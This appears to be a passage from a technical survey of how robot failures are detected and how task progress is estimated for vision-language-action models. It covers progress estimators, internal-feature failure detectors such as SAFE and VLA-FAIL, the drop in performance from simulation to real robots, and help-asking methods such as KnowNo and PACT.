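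A model's estimates of a robot's progress can rise even when the robot is doing the wrong task. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired simulated videos of a robot moving one object with an instruction to move a different one, so the correct progress was zero throughout. When the instruction was right, a progress model called RoboMeter ordered the frames almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98). With the wrong instruction, its estimates still rose during 76% of the video. The researchers' own system, in which one agent lists the events in the video and a second checks them against the frames before estimating progress, reduced this to 8%. The system can use later frames to interpret earlier ones, so it works only on recordings.

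Long tasks pose another problem, because a single frame may not show how far the robot has got. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 recordings of such tasks to test five models that estimate progress. In one, a robot pressed the same button eight times, and a model gave nearly the same estimate after every press. In another, a robot moved blocks to a mat and back, and the estimates fell each time it put a block back.

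The models' average errors were between 16 and 31 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers replaced the overall instruction with a description of the current step, the errors fell by 77% to 82%, to between 3 and 7 points. But the researchers wrote these descriptions by hand, marked where each step began and ended, and placed each estimate at the right point in the task.

Most of the improvement could come from that placement alone. The recordings average 4.6 steps, so each step covers about 22 points. If progress is steady within a step, always guessing the midpoint gives an average error of a quarter of the step, or about 5 points. When each estimate instead started from the model's own estimate at the end of the previous step, the errors fell by only 7% to 70%.

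The automatic version, ProgressCompass, is a fairer test. One vision-language model names the current step and describes what its completion should look like, RoboMeter estimates progress within the step, and another vision-language model checks whether the step is finished. ProgressCompass cut RoboMeter's error by 63%, from 25.4 points to 9.3. When the checking model didn't receive the description of the completed step, the error rose to 17.5 points, and the number of recordings in which the system got stuck on a step rose from 7 to 40.

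### Reading the robot's own model

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) predicts failure from the internal features of such a model, much as probes do for language-model agents. The detector works as follows:

1. Record successful and failed runs on several tasks, and label each whole run as a success or a failure.
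2. At every time step t, take the features e_t from the model's last layer, just before it produces a movement.
3. Train a small neural network g to turn the features into a score between 0 and 1, and add up the scores so far: s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t)). Training pushes this sum up in failed runs and down in successful ones.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit that changes over time. Conformal prediction sets the limit from successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of them should ever cross it.

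A second version replaces the sum with a network that has a memory. Either version adds less than a millisecond per step.

The researchers trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others. Its AUROC, averaged over four combinations of model and simulated benchmark, was 0.81 on new runs of the training tasks and 0.78 on unseen tasks, where the best alternative reached 0.74. In one benchmark, the simulator stopped a run as soon as it succeeded, so a detector that only counted steps would have scored perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers compared runs of each task at the same length.

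In one simulated test, the detector flagged 40% of the eventual failures after just one time step. Nothing could have gone wrong yet, so it was probably responding to the starting situation. An operator could use such a warning to decline the task. But false alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of the five benchmarks, including this one and the one with a real robot. As with other calibrated thresholds, the guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar tasks.

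Like StopLoss, *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even though a robot may pick up a carrot properly and then miss the bowl. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector to find the moment the run went wrong. In training, the highest failure score in a failed run has to exceed the highest in a successful one. The average score also has to be higher after the sharpest jump than before it. They report that the detector's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 points higher than that of the best earlier trained classifier, and that its alarms came close to the moments people had marked as the start of the failure.

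### Erratic movement and steady failure

A failing robot may move erratically, or it may smoothly repeat a grasp that keeps missing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a system with a separate monitor for each case. The first monitor checks whether successive plans are consistent. Robot models usually plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. The monitor samples many possible plans at each step and measures how much their distribution changes in the overlap. The second monitor is a vision-language model that checks the video for a lack of progress.

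Sampling many plans is slow with large models. In *SAFE*'s tests, one model took 2.2 times as long when it produced ten plans instead of one. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two signals that together add only 1% to 2% to the running time.

The first signal measures how far the model's features are from those in its training data. If f is the current list of features, μ their average in the training data and Σ a matrix describing how they vary together, the squared distance is

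(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, the squared distance is the square of the number of standard deviations between the value and the average. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is 3 standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 9.

The second signal measures how much each new plan differs from the previous one where the two overlap. It is high if, for example, the old plan was to move the hand right and the new plan is to move it left. The signal is the average difference in position divided by the amount of movement planned, because a given mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. A running average keeps a single change of plan from setting off the alarm, but it also delays the response to a real failure.

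The system raises an alarm if either signal crosses its limit. The researchers tested it on real robots with two models, X-VLA and π0.5. The results for five of the six tasks were:

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
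| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that triggered an alarm. These rates are rough because the researchers used 20 successful runs per task to set the limits, which left few successful runs for testing. With X-VLA on Stack T, only about 2% of the test runs were successes, so the false alarm rate of 0% means very little.

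Seligmann and colleagues compare delays using a score that combines the time of the alarm with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Lower scores are better, and a missed failure is counted as detected at the end of the run. On the Drawer task with X-VLA, feature distance scored 0.19 and comparing plans scored 0.33. Feature distance generally gave earlier warnings, while comparing plans worked well when the robot's movements became jerky.

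Both signals can miss a robot that confidently stops too soon or ignores its instructions, because its features and plans may look normal. The researchers suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases, as Sentinel does. Judging by the FailBench results, this would probably help most when the failure is easy to see.

### Learning only from successes

Collecting failed runs can be expensive and dangerous, so many detectors use only successful ones. They learn what normal operation looks like and flag anything unfamiliar. VLA-FAIL is one such detector. It computes its feature distance from only the robot's training data for the task, and sets its limits from successful runs.

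Other detectors in this group train a neural network to recognise familiar features. One method, random network distillation, trains the network to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network on familiar inputs. The trained network tends to copy poorly on unfamiliar inputs, so a large error suggests that the situation is new. Seligmann and colleagues found that two trained detectors performed about as well on average as their simpler distance formula.

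A weakness of all these methods is that a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation and fail in a familiar one. Feature distance alone caught 96% of failures on the Drawer task with X-VLA, but only 3% on Blocks and 1% on Kitchen with π0.5. Part of the problem may be that the limits were set from only a few runs, so one unusual success can push a limit too high. The robots had also been trained on the tasks in these tests. On a new task almost everything may look unfamiliar, which is why *SAFE* trains on failures too.

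### What changes on real robots

Detectors that work well in simulation can be much weaker on real robots. On a real arm with 13 tasks, the main *SAFE* detector had an AUROC of 0.87 on the training tasks but 0.64 on unseen ones. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. They also collected 30 successes and 30 failures for every real task, so the detector couldn't improve its score by identifying which tasks were hard.

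Sentinel's comparison of plans shows an even larger gap between simulated and real tasks. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with X-VLA and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The score averaged almost exactly 1 in simulation, but on the six real tasks it ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 and was below 0.6 on five. The simulated and real tasks differed, so the physical world may not explain the whole drop, but an operator can't rely on the simulated score.

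Simulation is a better guide for models that judge finished attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the 13 models ranked almost identically on real and simulated videos, and that simulated videos were only about 1 point easier on average. This may be because the models see only images and don't depend on how a particular robot's controller behaves.

Many of these tests also contain far more failures than a useful robot would produce. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, and its detector catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms in 10% of successful runs. It will raise 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so a person who answers every alarm will find nothing wrong more than half the time.

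### Asking for help

Live detectors can hand control to a person when they detect trouble. A robot can also ask before it acts, when it is unclear what the person wants. KnowNo, a method from 2023, does this for robots that use a language model to plan. The model lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

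Suppose someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model assigns a probability of 48% to the plastic bowl, 42% to the metal one and 10% to doing something else. Both bowls are above the threshold of 30%, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the probability for that bowl might have been 95%, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

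KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction. With a target of 85%, the remaining actions should include the right one at least 85% of the time in situations like those used to set the threshold. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so a robot that chooses the right bowl can still drop it.

Counting the remaining actions does not account for how much the choice matters. A robot unsure which of two identical cups to fetch would be as likely to ask as one that might put metal in a microwave. PACT, a method from 2026, instead weighs the burden of an interruption against the harm of an error. If the person always answers correctly, the simplest rule of this kind is Chow's rule, with asking in place of declining. At 48% confidence, the robot should ask when an error would be more than about 1.9 times as bad as asking, so it should ask about the metal bowl but fetch either cup without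 asking.
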